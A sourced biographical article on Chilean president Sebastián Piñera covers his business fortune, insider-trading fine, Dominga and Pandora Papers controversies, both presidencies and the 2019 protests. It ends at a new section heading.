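# Sebastián Piñera: economist, businessman, senator and twice President of Chile

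## Education, business career and conflicts of interest

Sebastián Piñera (1949–2024) was a Chilean economist, investor and politician who served as President of Chile from 2010 to 2014 and again from 2018 to 2022. He made a fortune in credit cards, aviation and television, and sat in the Senate from 1990 to 1998. In January 2010 he became the first conservative to win a Chilean presidential election since 1958. He died in a helicopter crash at Lake Ranco, in southern Chile, on 6 February 2024.

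Piñera's career spanned Chile's transition from military to civilian rule. In September 1973 the army general Augusto Pinochet overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and ruled as dictator until March 1990. Chileans had voted against extending his rule in a plebiscite in October 1988. Piñera voted No, unlike much of the Chilean right. After Pinochet left office, the Concertación, a centre-left coalition built around the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, governed for twenty years. Its main opponent was an alliance between National Renewal (Renovación Nacional), the centre-right party that Piñera led from 2001 to 2004, and the more conservative Independent Democratic Union. Presidents now serve four years and cannot run for immediate re-election, which is why Piñera's two terms alternate with those of the Socialist Michelle Bachelet.

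### An economist's training

Piñera earned his first degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile in 1971, finishing at the top of his class in commercial engineering, the Chilean name for a course in business and economics. In 1973 he left for Harvard to take a doctorate in economics. He completed it in either 1975, according to Infoplease's *Piñera, Sebastián*, or 1976, according to *Harvard Alumnus Presides Over Chile During Mine Crisis* (2010) in the university's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. The later year is more likely because he stayed three years and, according to the Chilean government biography reproduced in Columbia University's *Sebastián Piñera Echenique*, was back in Chile in 1976.

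His dissertation was a collection of essays on the economics of education in developing countries. In these years he worked as a consultant to the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank. *The economic cost of the "internal" brain drain* (Pinera, 1976), a World Bank staff paper, is about what developing countries lose when talent is wasted at home rather than lost abroad. At the United Nations commission for Latin America, he contributed to a project that mapped poverty across the region.

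In his best-known academic article, *The Old South's Stake in the Inter-Regional Movement of Slaves, 1850–1860* (Kotlikoff and Pinera, 1977), Piñera and his Harvard classmate Laurence Kotlikoff examined whether the older slave states of the American South had an economic interest in opening western land to slavery in the 1850s. More western land would have increased demand for slaves and raised the price of the people whom eastern planters held, but it would also have brought more competing crops to market. They built a two-region general equilibrium model, in which prices and the movement of slaves between regions adjust to each other, to separate the effect of extra land from the effect of slave sales themselves. They concluded that the Old South had no economic stake in the West. On their most conservative estimate, doubling the western lands in 1850 would have raised the Old South's wealth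 by less than two percent.

Back in Santiago, he taught economics at the Catholic University, the University of Chile and Adolfo Ibáñez University. He continued lecturing until 1988, though teaching had become a sideline long before then.

### Credit cards, an airline and a television channel

Piñera began building his fortune with credit cards. He obtained the right to represent Visa and MasterCard in Chile and founded a company, Bancard, to offer the cards there. The government biography dates this to 1976, but *Su Vida*, published by his own office, puts it in 1979. He later went into property, construction and publishing, and also represented Apple in Chile.

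Piñera became one of Chile's richest people through his investment in LAN, the formerly state-owned airline. In 1994, while a sitting senator, he bought shares in it from Scandinavian Airlines in a joint venture with the Cueto family. By early 2010 he owned 26.3% of the airline, a stake worth an estimated US$1.5 billion. He also owned the national television channel Chilevisión, 13% of the football club Colo-Colo, 9.7% of the upmarket private hospital Clínica Las Condes, and smaller stakes in several large Chilean companies. *Forbes* estimated his wealth at US$2.8 billion in February 2018 and at US$2.7 billion when he died, which made him the third-richest person in Chile.

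### The Banco de Talca warrant

The earliest dispute over Piñera's business conduct began before he held public office. In 1978 the banking regulator asked the directors of Banco de Talca, a provincial bank, for a plan to put its accounts in order. One director recommended Piñera and the economist Carlos Massad to the controlling shareholders, according to *Infinco y el grupo del Banco de Talca*, a book chapter on the affair. Piñera became the bank's general manager.

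In late August 1982, Judge Luis Correa Bulo charged Piñera with defrauding the bank and breaking the General Banking Law, and ordered his arrest. The police never carried out the order. Piñera stayed out of sight for 24 days, until the Supreme Court granted him an *amparo*, the Chilean form of habeas corpus, which removed the threat of prison. An appeals court had earlier refused it. Two of his associates spent three years in prison over the same affair, according to a press account in the Archivo Chile document collection.

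The case resurfaced in July 2009, during Piñera's second presidential campaign, when Mónica Madariaga, Pinochet's former justice minister, said she had intervened to keep Piñera out of jail. Within days the news site El Mostrador published the arrest order, as La Tercera (2009) reported. Piñera replied that the Supreme Court had declared him innocent. An *amparo* does not normally establish innocence, however, because it tests whether an arrest is lawful and does not weigh the evidence as a trial would. Madariaga's statement was one participant's recollection of events 27 years earlier. A judge did charge Piñera, but no court convicted him.

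### The fine over LAN shares

On 24 July 2006 Piñera, then a director of LAN, bought 3 million of the airline's shares through his company Santa Cecilia for 9,840 million pesos, or 3,280 pesos a share. He already knew LAN's second-quarter results, which the airline had not yet published. On 6 July 2007 the securities regulator, the Superintendencia de Valores y Seguros (SVS), fined him 19,470 *unidades de fomento* (an inflation-linked unit of account), or about US$690,000.

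Article 165 of Chile's Securities Market Law forbids anyone with inside information to exploit it, or to buy the securities concerned, whatever their reason for buying. The securities regulator, SVS, found that Piñera had broken the ban on buying. It ruled out that he had exploited the information, because he had shown that his knowledge of the accounts had not led him to buy. SVS set the fine at the difference between the price he paid and the price once the results were public, plus a tenth. LAN shares opened at 3,390 pesos on 26 July, 110 pesos above his price. The difference on 3 million shares was 330 million pesos, so the fine was 363 million.

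Piñera maintained that he had committed no crime, but he paid the fine and did not challenge it in court. Lan Airlines' *Form 6-K* (2007), a filing with the US securities regulator, gave American investors an account favourable to the airline's directors. It described the breach as alleged and stressed that the SVS had treated unpublished accounts as inside information in themselves. The case raised a real legal question about what a director should do when he sees the figures after placing an order with his broker. The criminal lawyer Bascuñán Rodríguez later criticised the regulator's view of such orders in *El estatus en el derecho chileno de las operaciones con valores*.

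Juan José Cueto, a fellow director, bought 250,000 LAN shares on the same day as Piñera, also with knowledge of the accounts, and the SVS fined him under the same rule. Cueto challenged the fine, but a civil court in Santiago upheld it in January 2009 (SVS, 2009), and the Supreme Court later confirmed it, according to The Clinic's *Suprema ratifica multa contra Juan Cueto, uno de los dueños de LAN*. Piñera's own fine never came before a judge, but it is hard to see why he would have fared better.

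Piñera's opponent Eduardo Frei raised the fine in the first televised debate of the 2009 campaign. President Bachelet, signing a law on corporate governance, called the use of inside information "an unacceptable practice". The press account in Archivo Chile described the remark as aimed at Piñera. Her wording was harsher than the regulator's finding that he had made a purchase he should not have made. The regulator expressly said that the finding did not concern the use of inside information.

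### Blind trusts and the sales of 2010

In April 2009, while still a candidate, Piñera placed his shares in listed companies in blind trusts, under which four fund managers would run the investments without his direction. No law required him to do so, as Oficina de Sebastián Piñera points out. The trusts held about US$400 million. They excluded his largest interests, the airline LAN and Chilevisión, but he promised to deal with LAN before taking office on 11 March 2010.

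Piñera's delay in selling his LAN stake disrupted trading on the Santiago stock exchange. He held much of the stake through Axxion, a listed company, and after his election victory on 17 January investors rushed to buy Axxion shares, expecting a sale. The exchange interrupted trading three times in a week. Axxion's shares more than tripled and then fell 39% in one day. Bachelet's finance minister, Andrés Velasco, urged the president-elect to get the sale "sorted out quickly". On 5 February Piñera confirmed a plan to sell the whole stake, on which the Cueto family had the first option to buy. He sold it in several rounds, finishing in March, the month of his inauguration. He had sold his part of Clínica Las Condes for US$37.85 million in mid-February.

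Piñera took longer to sell Chilevisión. He first proposed giving the channel to his own non-profit foundation, under rules that would have let him remove and replace its president at will. Cristián Larroulet, a minister in his government, defended the plan as fulfilling a promise to withdraw from private companies, though it would have left Piñera with much of the control. Piñera eventually sold the channel to the American group Time Warner for US$160 million, but only after becoming president, so he owned a national broadcaster for some months while in office. Because the law did not require even the trusts, the dispute over timing remained political.

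The family also had money abroad. The investigative outlet CIPER later revealed that Piñera's declaration of assets had omitted Bancard International Development, a company in the British Virgin Islands. His office replied, in a statement carried by CNN Chile, that the company was legal and that its shares belonged to a private investment fund in which neither he nor his wife held any part. The central question in the Dominga affair was whether a president has a conflict of interest over assets that belong to his family.

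### Dominga and the Pandora Papers

Dominga was a US$2.5 billion plan to build two open-pit iron and copper mines and a port near a reserve in northern Chile that shelters most of the country's Humboldt penguins. The Piñera family owned a stake and sold it in December 2010, nine months into Piñera's first term, to Carlos Alberto Délano, his old friend and business partner. Transparency International reports that the parties signed two contracts, one in Chile for US$14 million and one in the British Virgin Islands for US$138 million.

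The offshore contract split the price into three instalments. The last, of US$9.9 million, was due only if the government did not introduce environmental protections that would block the mine. Piñera's family therefore stood to gain if his government left the area unprotected. In 2011 the environmental authority declined to make the site a reserve, according to La Voz. Reporters could not establish whether Délano paid the final instalment.

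Prosecutors first looked at the sale in 2017, when Piñera was running for a second term. Manuel Guerra, the regional prosecutor for eastern Santiago, questioned him for more than three hours that May as an *imputado* (suspect), a status that in Chile precedes any formal charge. The inquiry also covered purchases of shares in Exalmar, a Peruvian fishing company, made while Piñera was president. According to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Fiscal Guerra* (2017), Guerra said the next day that some steps were pending but that he saw no clear sign of a crime. Piñera's lawyers asked for a full and final dismissal, arguing in their brief, *Escrito Sebastián Piñera*, that the facts amounted to no offence and that the investigation had established his innocence. The case closed that year without a charge.

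The case reopened because of the Pandora Papers, a leak of 11.9 million confidential files on offshore companies that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners began to publish on 3 October 2021. The ICIJ's Chilean partners, CIPER and LaBot, had found the British Virgin Islands contract among the files. Five days later prosecutors opened an inquiry into possible bribery and tax offences. According to La Prensa Latina, they explained that the English-language contract was new evidence because the 2017 file had not contained it. However, Al Jazeera's *Chile's billionaire president under scrutiny over Pandora leak* (2021) reported that the earlier investigators did have a preliminary agreement outlining the conditions of the deal. If so, they already knew at least some of the signed contract's terms.

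Piñera responded on 4 October that nobody had informed him of the sale, that it was lawful and that the public had known the details for years, as El Sur's *Dominga* (2021) reported. He also pointed to the 2009 blind trust, but this part of his defence looks weaker than the rest because his own office said the trust covered shares in listed companies, and Dominga was a private mining venture. That left his statement that he had not known about the sale, which neither the leaked contract nor the reporting on it disproved.

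The opposition sought to impeach Piñera before prosecutors had finished their inquiry. Under Chile's impeachment procedure, the Chamber of Deputies brings a "constitutional accusation" and the Senate judges it. The Chamber voted to impeach him on 9 November 2021, by 78 votes to 67. His lawyer, Jorge Gálvez, told the Senate that there was no evidence the president knew of the deal, and that the accusation was an electoral manoeuvre less than a week before a national vote. Deputy Gael Yeomans, speaking for the accusers, argued that proof of a crime was irrelevant because the contract left the family's private gain "directly linked to the public administration". Removing Piñera required 29 votes, two-thirds of the Senate, but the better supported of the two charges received 24. He stayed in office, ICIJ reported, with the criminal inquiry still open.

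That inquiry never led to a charge. A court dismissed the case in February 2024, shortly after his death, and one of the complainants asked for it to be reopened. On 9 May 2024 a Santiago judge, Freddy Cubillos Jofré, refused, holding that the deal did not "constitute a crime" and that the nature of the business justified signing the contract in the British Virgin Islands, according to ICIJ's *Chilean court dismisses Pandora probe into deceased former President Sebastián Piñera*. The ruling probably settles the criminal question, but it does not answer Yeomans's complaint about a conflict of interest, which did not depend on a conviction. A committee of ministers had unanimously rejected the mine in January 2023, citing the ecological value of the area, as ICIJ's *Chile rejects Dominga mining project* reported, and the owners said they would appeal.

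Allegations against Guerra, who ran the first investigation, have since cast doubt on it. On 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to proceed against him for aggravated bribery, breach of secrecy and knowingly unjust decisions in several cases, including Exalmar-Dominga. They allege that he repeatedly asked a well-connected lawyer, Luis Hermosilla, for favours, including private meetings with Piñera, while he passed on confidential information and made improper decisions in his cases. In its ruling, the court said expressly that it was not establishing facts or guilt (Poder Judicial, 2026). Guerra says he is innocent and acted on legal grounds.

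Guerra told prosecutors in July 2026 that he had met alone with Piñera, then president, in January 2020 at the home of the former interior minister Andrés Chadwick. Chadwick had earlier denied that the meeting took place, according to *Manuel Guerra ante fiscalía* (Parra Tapia, 2026). The meeting came more than two years after the Dominga case had closed, so on its own it is weak evidence of why Guerra closed it.

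The more detailed testimony so far concerns another case, over illegal campaign finance by the business group Penta, which Délano controlled with a partner. Guerra dropped the bribery allegations against both men in July 2018. Parra Tapia (2026) reports in *Los testimonios que apuntan a cómo Guerra dejó offside al CDE* that, according to a lawyer for the state's legal service, Guerra had assured her she could still pursue the allegations, then cut the relevant facts from the case at the hearing. If a court accepts her account, it will be harder to rely on Guerra's handling of the Dominga sale, because Délano was the buyer there too. In December 2026 Guerra was in pretrial detention, according to 24 Horas' *Las platas de Manuel Guerra* (2026), and no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

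## From the Senate to the first presidency, 1989–2014

Piñera was already wealthy when he first ran for office in 1989, and he came to the Chilean right from outside it. He later called himself "almost" a Christian Democrat. His father was a Christian Democrat who served as ambassador to Belgium and then to the United Nations, but his brother José was a minister under Pinochet and wrote the dictatorship's labour code. After voting No in the 1988 plebiscite, Sebastián supported the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei Ruiz-Tagle's bid to become a presidential candidate. A year later he ran for the Senate as an independent on the right's list, won a seat for eastern Santiago and joined National Renewal.

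### Eight years in the Senate

Piñera was one of a group of younger National Renewal leaders who wanted a democratic right wing at some distance from Pinochet. The Concertación needed their support for its first major bill, a 1990 tax increase to pay for social spending, because nine senators appointed by the outgoing regime were likely to vote with the opposition. Boylan's *Taxation and Transition* describes how the government negotiated with National Renewal before going to Congress. The party got the revenue target cut from 3% to 2% of national product, the proposed corporate tax rate cut from 20% to 15%, and value-added tax raised from 16% to 18%. The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 2. Piñera sat on the Senate's finance committee, but it is unclear how much of the bargaining he did himself.

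Only one of the 45 bills Piñera sponsored as a senator, 34 of them alone, became law, according to Araya's *Casinos, bancos y amnistía marcan paso de Piñera por el Senado* (2009). That law added the word "married" to the Civil Code's definition of adultery as it applied to men. Congress shelved 36 others, including proposals for gaming rooms in every municipality and a casino at a ski resort. Araya's tally appeared in the middle of a presidential campaign, and it is a harsh way to judge an opposition senator, since Chilean presidents largely control what Congress debates. Piñera's fellow senators, however, voted him best senator jointly with Andrés Zaldívar, according to Oficina de Sebastián Piñera. Frei, his opponent in a later presidential election, wrote the prologue to Monckeberg's *He dicho* (2025), a book on Piñera's years as a senator.

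He was less consistent about the dictatorship than his No vote suggests. In June 1995 he introduced a bill to extend Pinochet's 1978 amnesty to crimes committed between then and March 1990, but withdrew it after it had been through committee. When British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at the request of the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón, Piñera opposed the detention as an attack on Chile's sovereignty and dignity. Frei's government also objected on grounds of sovereignty.

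Ambition partly explains this. In 1992 Piñera was competing for National Renewal's presidential nomination with Evelyn Matthei, a deputy who had once worked for him at Bancard. He needed the support of conservatives who distrusted him, and on 16 July he had breakfast with Pinochet, who still commanded the army. La Nación's *El día de 1992 en que Pinochet le hizo un guiño* (2006) recounts the meeting and cites a 1992 magazine report that Piñera no longer intended to support some constitutional reforms, such as abolishing the appointed senators. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, the leader of the party's old guard, compared him to a smuggler's suitcase with a false bottom. A few weeks later the army illegally recorded Piñera planning how to discredit Matthei on a television programme, and the resulting scandal ended both candidacies.

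### The elections of 2005–06 and 2009–10

Piñera returned to full-time business in 1998 and to a leading role in politics in May 2001, when he became president of National Renewal, a post he held until March 2004. The party was expected to support Joaquín Lavín of the Independent Democratic Union in the 2005 presidential election, but in May of that year Piñera announced that he would run himself. He came second in December with 25.4% of the vote, behind Michelle Bachelet's 45.9% and ahead of Lavín. Bachelet won the run-off in January 2006 by 53.5% to 46.5%.

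He spent the next four years preparing to run again. More than 1,200 professionals drafted policies for him in 37 working groups, and in May 2009 the two main parties of the right joined smaller groups in the Coalition for Change. His campaign sought centrist voters. One television spot featured a gay couple, a first for a Chilean presidential campaign.

On 13 December 2009 Piñera won 44.05% of the vote, against 29.6% for Frei, whom the Concertación had nominated again after his 1994–2000 presidency. Bachelet was leaving office with approval of around 80%, but she could not stand again and her popularity did not transfer to Frei. Marco Enríquez-Ominami, a young deputy who had left the Socialist Party, ran against the coalition, and he and the left-wing candidate Jorge Arrate took most of the remaining vote.

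That split decided the election. Piñera needed only about six more points in the run-off, from the 26% of voters who had chosen neither finalist. Frei gained almost 19 points but still lost, by 48.39% to 51.61%, on 17 January 2010. Mella, in *Efectos sociales del terremoto en Chile y gestión política de la reconstrucción*, calls the margin fragile but sufficient. Piñera had added five points to his 2006 result, enough to end twenty years of Concertación government.

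### Rebuilding after the earthquake

At 3:34 a.m. on 27 February 2010, twelve days before Piñera took office, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck central and southern Chile and caused a tsunami that hit the coast. It left 551 people dead or missing. Three-quarters of Chile's population lived in the affected regions. In a later speech, Piñera put the damage at more than US$30 billion, or 18% of national product (Oficina Sebastián Piñera, *Presidente Piñera entrega inédita cuenta pública del proceso de reconstrucción*, 2014). The disaster destroyed or badly damaged some 220,000 homes, nearly 4,000 schools and 298 bridges.

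The government estimated that rebuilding after the 2010 earthquake would cost the state about US$8.4 billion over four years. Piñera raised taxes to help pay for it, which few people had expected from a conservative businessman. Corporate income tax rose from 17% to 20% for 2011, and was due to fall to 18.5% for 2012 and then return to 17%. Mining companies could choose to pay a higher royalty in exchange for a longer guarantee of stable tax terms. Budget cuts, borrowing and the state's copper savings provided much of the rest.

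Another law, in 2010, gave tax benefits to people and companies who donated to a reconstruction fund. The charity Desafío Levantemos Chile complained that the law set no deadlines for deciding which works qualified. The complaint appears in the Delegación Presidencial para la Reconstrucción's *Diagnóstico Estado de la Reconstrucción Terremoto y Tsunami* (2014), a review that Bachelet ordered when she returned to the presidency.

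By Piñera's account, all children were able to start the school year within 45 days, and the country had put up 75,000 emergency homes within 90 days. Permanent housing took longer, partly because the government let most families rebuild on their own land. About 160,000 homes went up this way across hundreds of towns and villages, so builders could not put up large numbers of houses on a single site.

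On the fourth anniversary of the 2010 earthquake, two weeks before leaving office, Piñera reported that families were living in more than 200,000 of the 222,000 homes the state had undertaken to rebuild or repair. Another 20,000 were under construction, and work had not started on 175. He also counted eight rebuilt hospitals and 2,353 rebuilt or repaired schools. According to La Patria's *Piñera cerró su última gira con el balance pos terremoto*, his government put overall progress at 97%, but by his own figures only about 90% of the homes were finished.

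The count of unstarted homes may also have been too low. In February 2015 the housing ministry said that work had not begun on 1.2% of housing solutions, or about 2,700 homes if the total was still 222,000 (Mediabanco, 2015). The two governments may have been counting different things, and nobody had a firm baseline. The researcher Letelier, quoted in Mediabanco's *Cómo estar preparados de mejor manera ante una catástrofe*, called it "inconceivable" that Chile had needed almost four years to compile reliable records of the damage.

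Bachelet's review accepted that the programme had delivered homes and repaired infrastructure. Its main criticism was that each ministry had worked through its own list of losses and nobody had planned for towns as a whole. The review also found that many families could not claim a subsidy because they had no up-to-date title to their property, and that some builders abandoned sites because the state housing service paid them late. It found that owners in several damaged apartment blocks had to give up their share of the property and their right to sue the state before they could receive a subsidy. Concha-Saldias found a related weakness in the countryside, where the state left the supply of replacement housing almost entirely to private organisations.

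The review came from Piñera's political opponents, but its examples are specific, and many of the problems predated his government. On balance, rebuilding roughly nine homes in ten within four years was a considerable achievement, though the process was much harder on the people affected than his anniversary speech suggested.

### The rescue at the San José mine

On 5 August 2010 a rockfall trapped 33 men about 700 metres underground in the San José copper and gold mine, near Copiapó in the Atacama Desert. The mine's private owners had neither the money nor the equipment for a rescue. Piñera cut short a visit to Colombia, went to the site and had the state take over the rescue.

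Piñera took a political risk by taking charge of the rescue, because for seventeen days nobody on the surface knew whether the miners were alive. He could reasonably have left the mine's owners to answer for any deaths. He kept his mining minister, Laurence Golborne, at the mine and brought in André Sougarret, an engineer from the state copper company Codelco, to run the operation. He also dismissed the head of the mine safety regulator.

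Sougarret's team drilled several narrow boreholes at once, since any single one was likely to miss. On 22 August a drill reached the miners' refuge, and the miners used it to send up a note that all 33 were well. To get them out, the government again drilled in parallel, using three different rigs on three separate shafts. The second shaft broke through first, on 9 October. On 12 and 13 October, after the men had spent 69 days underground, rescuers lifted them out one at a time in a steel capsule. Piñera waited at the top, and television carried the scene around the world.

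Piñera's approval rose to 63% in October 2010, the month the 33 miners trapped in the San José mine were rescued. It was his highest rating of his first term in the polling firm Adimark's survey. Engineers and drillers carried out the rescue, but Piñera had committed the state's money and his own reputation to it when the miners would most likely all be found dead.

The goodwill did not last. In January 2011 his government announced a 16.8% increase in the price of natural gas in Magallanes, Chile's cold southernmost region. Residents blocked the roads, stranding some 1,500 tourists in a national park, and Piñera replaced his energy minister with Golborne.

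### The student protests of 2011

A larger revolt began in the universities and secondary schools a few months later. Chilean families paid most of the cost of higher education, often with state-guaranteed bank loans, and many schools that received public money were businesses. The law had required universities to be non-profit since 1981, but some owners took profits anyway, for example by renting buildings to their own institutions. Students demanded free, good public education, an end to profit-making and the transfer of state schools from municipalities to central government. They occupied schools for months, and their marches drew huge crowds.

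Piñera, whose doctoral thesis was on education, responded as an economist. In a national broadcast on 5 July, he offered a US$4 billion education fund but rejected public ownership of schools. He also defended profit-making in education and proposed to legalise and regulate it. Later that month he described education as a consumer good. He argued that private providers had greatly expanded access and that the state should pay for poorer students, wherever they studied, but not for the rich. The students saw this as a defence of the system they were protesting against.

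He replaced his education minister, Joaquín Lavín, in July, and the government made larger concessions. It cut the interest rate on state-guaranteed student loans to 2% and tripled the number of higher education scholarships, according to Oficina de Sebastián Piñera. In 2012 Congress passed a tax reform that fixed corporate tax at 20%, which made the temporary increase introduced after the earthquake permanent in order to fund education. Students with loans gained substantially, but the structure of the system stayed in place. The dispute over profit continued until April 2013, when the Senate impeached and removed Harald Beyer, another of his education ministers, for failing to enforce the ban on profit in universities.

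Piñera's approval fell to 22% in August 2011, according to the pollster CERC. Some polls ranked him the least popular Chilean leader since Pinochet. His support was already slipping during the gas dispute, before the student marches, so the students probably do not account for the whole fall. His approval recovered to about 50% by the time he left office in March 2014. The protests had a longer effect on policy, as free university tuition and a much larger tax reform became central promises of Bachelet's successful 2013 campaign.

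### Social laws and the memory of the dictatorship

Outside education, Piñera often legislated closer to the centre than his coalition wanted. In 2011 he extended paid postnatal leave from twelve weeks to twenty-four and let mothers transfer part of the extra time to fathers. In July 2012 he signed Chile's first general anti-discrimination law, which had been in Congress for seven years. Chileans call it the Zamudio law after Daniel Zamudio, a young gay man whose murder that March had shocked the country. Piñera also helped found the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc with Colombia, Mexico and Peru, in 2011–12.

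His sharpest break with the right came in 2013, as Chile approached the fortieth anniversary of Pinochet's coup. In a newspaper interview, he said the dictatorship had many "passive accomplices", including judges and journalists, who knew about its abuses and did nothing or preferred not to know. The phrase offended many on his side. Some of them had held office under Pinochet, as had members of Piñera's government.

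In September he closed Cordillera, a prison on an army base where ten officers convicted of killings and other abuses lived in cabins with access to tennis courts. He gave "equality before law" and the inmates' security as his reasons (Fox News, *Chile's president closes luxury prison for dictatorship-era criminals*). Cordillera had 35 guards for its ten inmates, while ordinary prisons had one guard for every fifty (Henao, 2013, *Chile shuts luxury jail for dictatorship criminals*). The officers were moved to another special prison, still separate from ordinary prisoners.

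Evelyn Matthei, his rival in 1992 and the daughter of a member of Pinochet's junta, was the right's presidential candidate that year. Bachelet beat her in the December run-off by 62% to 38%. Some conservatives blamed Piñera's remarks, though Bachelet had led the polls long before he made them. In a later presidential race, a spokesman for the left-wing candidate Jeannette Jara applied the phrase to right-wing parties that had stayed silent about a proposal to pardon former soldiers, La Tercera's *Cómplice pasivo* reported.

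### Growth, jobs and poverty

Piñera had promised average growth of 6% a year and a million new jobs. Chile's central bank recorded growth of 5% to 6% in each of his first three years and about 4% in 2013. His office gives an average of 5.3% and claims more than a million new jobs, while Piñera himself spoke of 990,000 at the end of his term. Unemployment fell from about 9% in early 2010 to about 6% four years later, according to the national statistics institute.

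The official household survey, Casen, shows a large fall in poverty, though its size depends on how poverty is defined. On the measure in use when Piñera took office, the rate fell from 15.1% in 2009 to 7.8% in 2013. A stricter measure, which the government adopted later, shows a fall from 25.3% to 14.4%. Almost all of the improvement on the older measure came after 2011. When the government announced in 2012 that the rate on that measure had fallen to 14.4%, critics pointed out that the change was within the survey's margin of error and depended on the late addition of an income question. Neither problem could explain the much larger fall in the 2013 survey.

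Circumstances favoured him. The economy had shrunk in 2009 during the global financial crisis, so some of the early growth was recovery, and rebuilding after the earthquake created work for construction firms. Copper, which brings in about half of Chile's export earnings, rose from an average of about US$2.30 a pound in 2009 to US$4.00 in 2011. The price then slipped, and economic growth slowed in 2013 and dropped to about 2% in 2014. Piñera's supporters blamed Bachelet's tax plans for the 2014 drop, but the slowdown had begun before she took office.

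Policy did make some difference. Public spending on reconstruction supported demand, and a new family income programme reached 218,000 families, by his office's count. The office also credits measures such as longer maternity leave and a wage subsidy for women with helping to create 576,000 jobs for women. This claim is harder to accept, because women had been entering the workforce in growing numbers for years and a strong labour market would have drawn many of them in anyway. Copper and recovery probably account for most of the growth, and the growth for much of the fall in poverty. Piñera's government can fairly claim to have managed the boom competently and directed some of the proceeds to poorer households.

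## The second presidency, 2018–2022, and death in 2024

Piñera spent Bachelet's second term preparing to succeed her again. Her government raised company taxes and began to make university free for poorer students, but growth averaged under 2% a year, and a scandal over a bank loan to her daughter-in-law's company made her much less popular. In July 2017 he won the right's primary with 58% of the vote.

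In the first round, on 19 November 2017, Piñera took 36.6%, well below what the polls had forecast. Alejandro Guillier, a centre-left senator, came second with 22.7%, only just ahead of Beatriz Sánchez of the new left-wing Broad Front. José Antonio Kast, running to Piñera's right, took 8%. Piñera then promised free tuition for more students in technical education, a policy he had resisted in 2011, and won the run-off on 17 December by 54.6% to 45.4%.

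His programme promised to double the growth rate, cut company tax from 27% to 25%, make employers pay into workers' pensions and get tougher on crime. The economy grew by about 4% in 2018. His coalition held only 72 of the 155 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and a minority in the Senate, and the tax law that Congress passed in January 2020 kept the rate for large companies at 27% and raised the top rate of income tax to 40%.

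### From a fare rise to a state of emergency

On 4 October 2019 a panel of transport experts announced a rise of 30 pesos, about four US cents, in the Santiago metro fare. School students began jumping the ticket barriers on 7 October, and the economy minister advised commuters to travel early, when the fare was lower. On 8 October Piñera described Chile as an oasis in a troubled Latin America. By 17 October crowds were evading fares and wrecking turnstiles at more than a dozen stations, according to OHCHR (2019), the UN human rights office's report on the protests.

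On the evening of 18 October rioters set fire to stations across the city. A photograph showed Piñera at a pizzeria that evening, celebrating a grandchild's birthday. He declared a state of emergency that night, which allowed him to restrict movement and put soldiers in charge of public order. The next day he suspended the fare rise and imposed a curfew, but the protests had already spread beyond Santiago, and people were also marching over private pensions, health care, debt and low pay. Half of Chilean workers earned less than US$500 a month.

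On the night of Sunday 20 October 2019, Piñera said that Chile was "at war against a powerful and implacable enemy" (Austral Valdivia, 2019). He meant the people who had attacked the metro and supermarkets, and he said their logistics were typical of a criminal organisation. No court has since found that a single organisation directed the attacks. General Javier Iturriaga, whom Piñera had put in charge of security in Santiago, told reporters on 21 October that he was not at war with anyone.

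Piñera had used the phrase at least 14 times before, according to Espinoza's *Enemigo poderoso e implacable que no respeta a nada ni a nadie*. But with troops on the streets under a curfew, it sounded like a description of the protesters. In *Metáforas presidenciales durante el estallido social chileno de 2019*, Valenzuela-Valenzuela and Cartes-Velásquez examined seven of his speeches from that week and concluded that he treated the demonstrations as obstacles on the country's road to development.

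Two days after the "war" speech, Piñera asked Chileans to forgive his "lack of vision" but kept the soldiers in the streets (Canal Abierto, 2019). He also announced a "social agenda" with higher state pensions, a guaranteed minimum income, a freeze on electricity prices and a new tax on high earners. The protests continued, and on 25 October some 1.2 million people marched in Santiago, the largest demonstration the city had seen. Three days later he replaced his interior and finance ministers. He let the state of emergency lapse, and then cancelled two international summits Chile was about to host.

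A poll by Espacio Público and Ipsos in late November, summarised by the Embassy of Japan in Chile, suggests why the concessions were poorly received. Half of respondents thought the country's leaders lacked empathy and an understanding of people's suffering. 51% chose pension reform as a way out of the crisis, ahead of a higher minimum wage and better health care.

### Deaths, eye injuries and the official findings

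By 19 November prosecutors were investigating 26 deaths, many of them in fires at looted buildings. Two people had died in police custody, and prosecutors linked four other deaths to state agents. The UN team examined four such cases. Soldiers shot two unarmed men in their twenties, Romario Veloz and Kevin Gómez, in the Coquimbo region on 20 October. A navy truck ran over Manuel Rebolledo in Talcahuano the next day, and Alexis Núñez died after police beat him in Santiago.

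Eye injuries became the symbol of the police response. The Carabineros, Chile's police, fired shotgun pellets at crowds, often at close range. Two universities found that these supposedly rubber pellets were only 20% rubber. The National Human Rights Institute (INDH), an autonomous state body, had counted 352 people with eye injuries by 6 December and 460 by the following March.

OHCHR found reasonable grounds to believe that police and soldiers had committed a high number of serious violations, including torture, sexual violence and arbitrary detention. It called the policing of demonstrations "fundamentally repressive". Its team documented 113 cases of torture and ill-treatment and 24 of sexual violence, according to The Irish Times' *Chile must prosecute police, army for violence against protesters*. The INDH devoted its *Informe Anual sobre la situación de los Derechos Humanos en Chile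 2019* (2019) to the first six weeks of the crisis. Its director, Sergio Micco, called the violations the most serious and numerous since 1989, according to Al Jazeera's *Chile rights abuses at worst since dictatorship* (2019).

Piñera had already conceded part of this. On 17 November he said that in some cases police had broken their protocols and used excessive force, and he promised that prosecutors and courts would do their work. When the UN report came out in December, Lorena Recabarren, the undersecretary for human rights, said some of its conclusions were based on inaccurate or outdated information, though she welcomed its recommendations. Some of Piñera's supporters distrusted the report because Bachelet, his old rival, then headed the UN office. Their suspicion is unconvincing because his government had invited the mission, the team reported unrestricted access, and the INDH reached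 much the same conclusions.

The government also pointed to violence by protesters. The justice ministry counted 2,792 injured police officers by 10 December, and the government put the damage from arson and looting at US$3 billion, according to *Chile police committed serious human rights abuses* (2019). The UN report acknowledged the attacks on police and the looting, but found that officers regularly failed to tell violent protesters from peaceful ones.

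Prosecutions moved slowly. Prosecutors had opened 2,670 investigations by 26 November, yet the UN team knew of only nine people charged. That day Human Rights Watch (2019) met Piñera to recommend police reforms. That evening a police officer fired a tear gas canister that blinded Fabiola Campillai, a factory worker on her way to a night shift. In 2022 a court sentenced the officer to 12 years in prison. By then voters had elected Campillai to the Senate.

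### The November agreement and two failed constitutions

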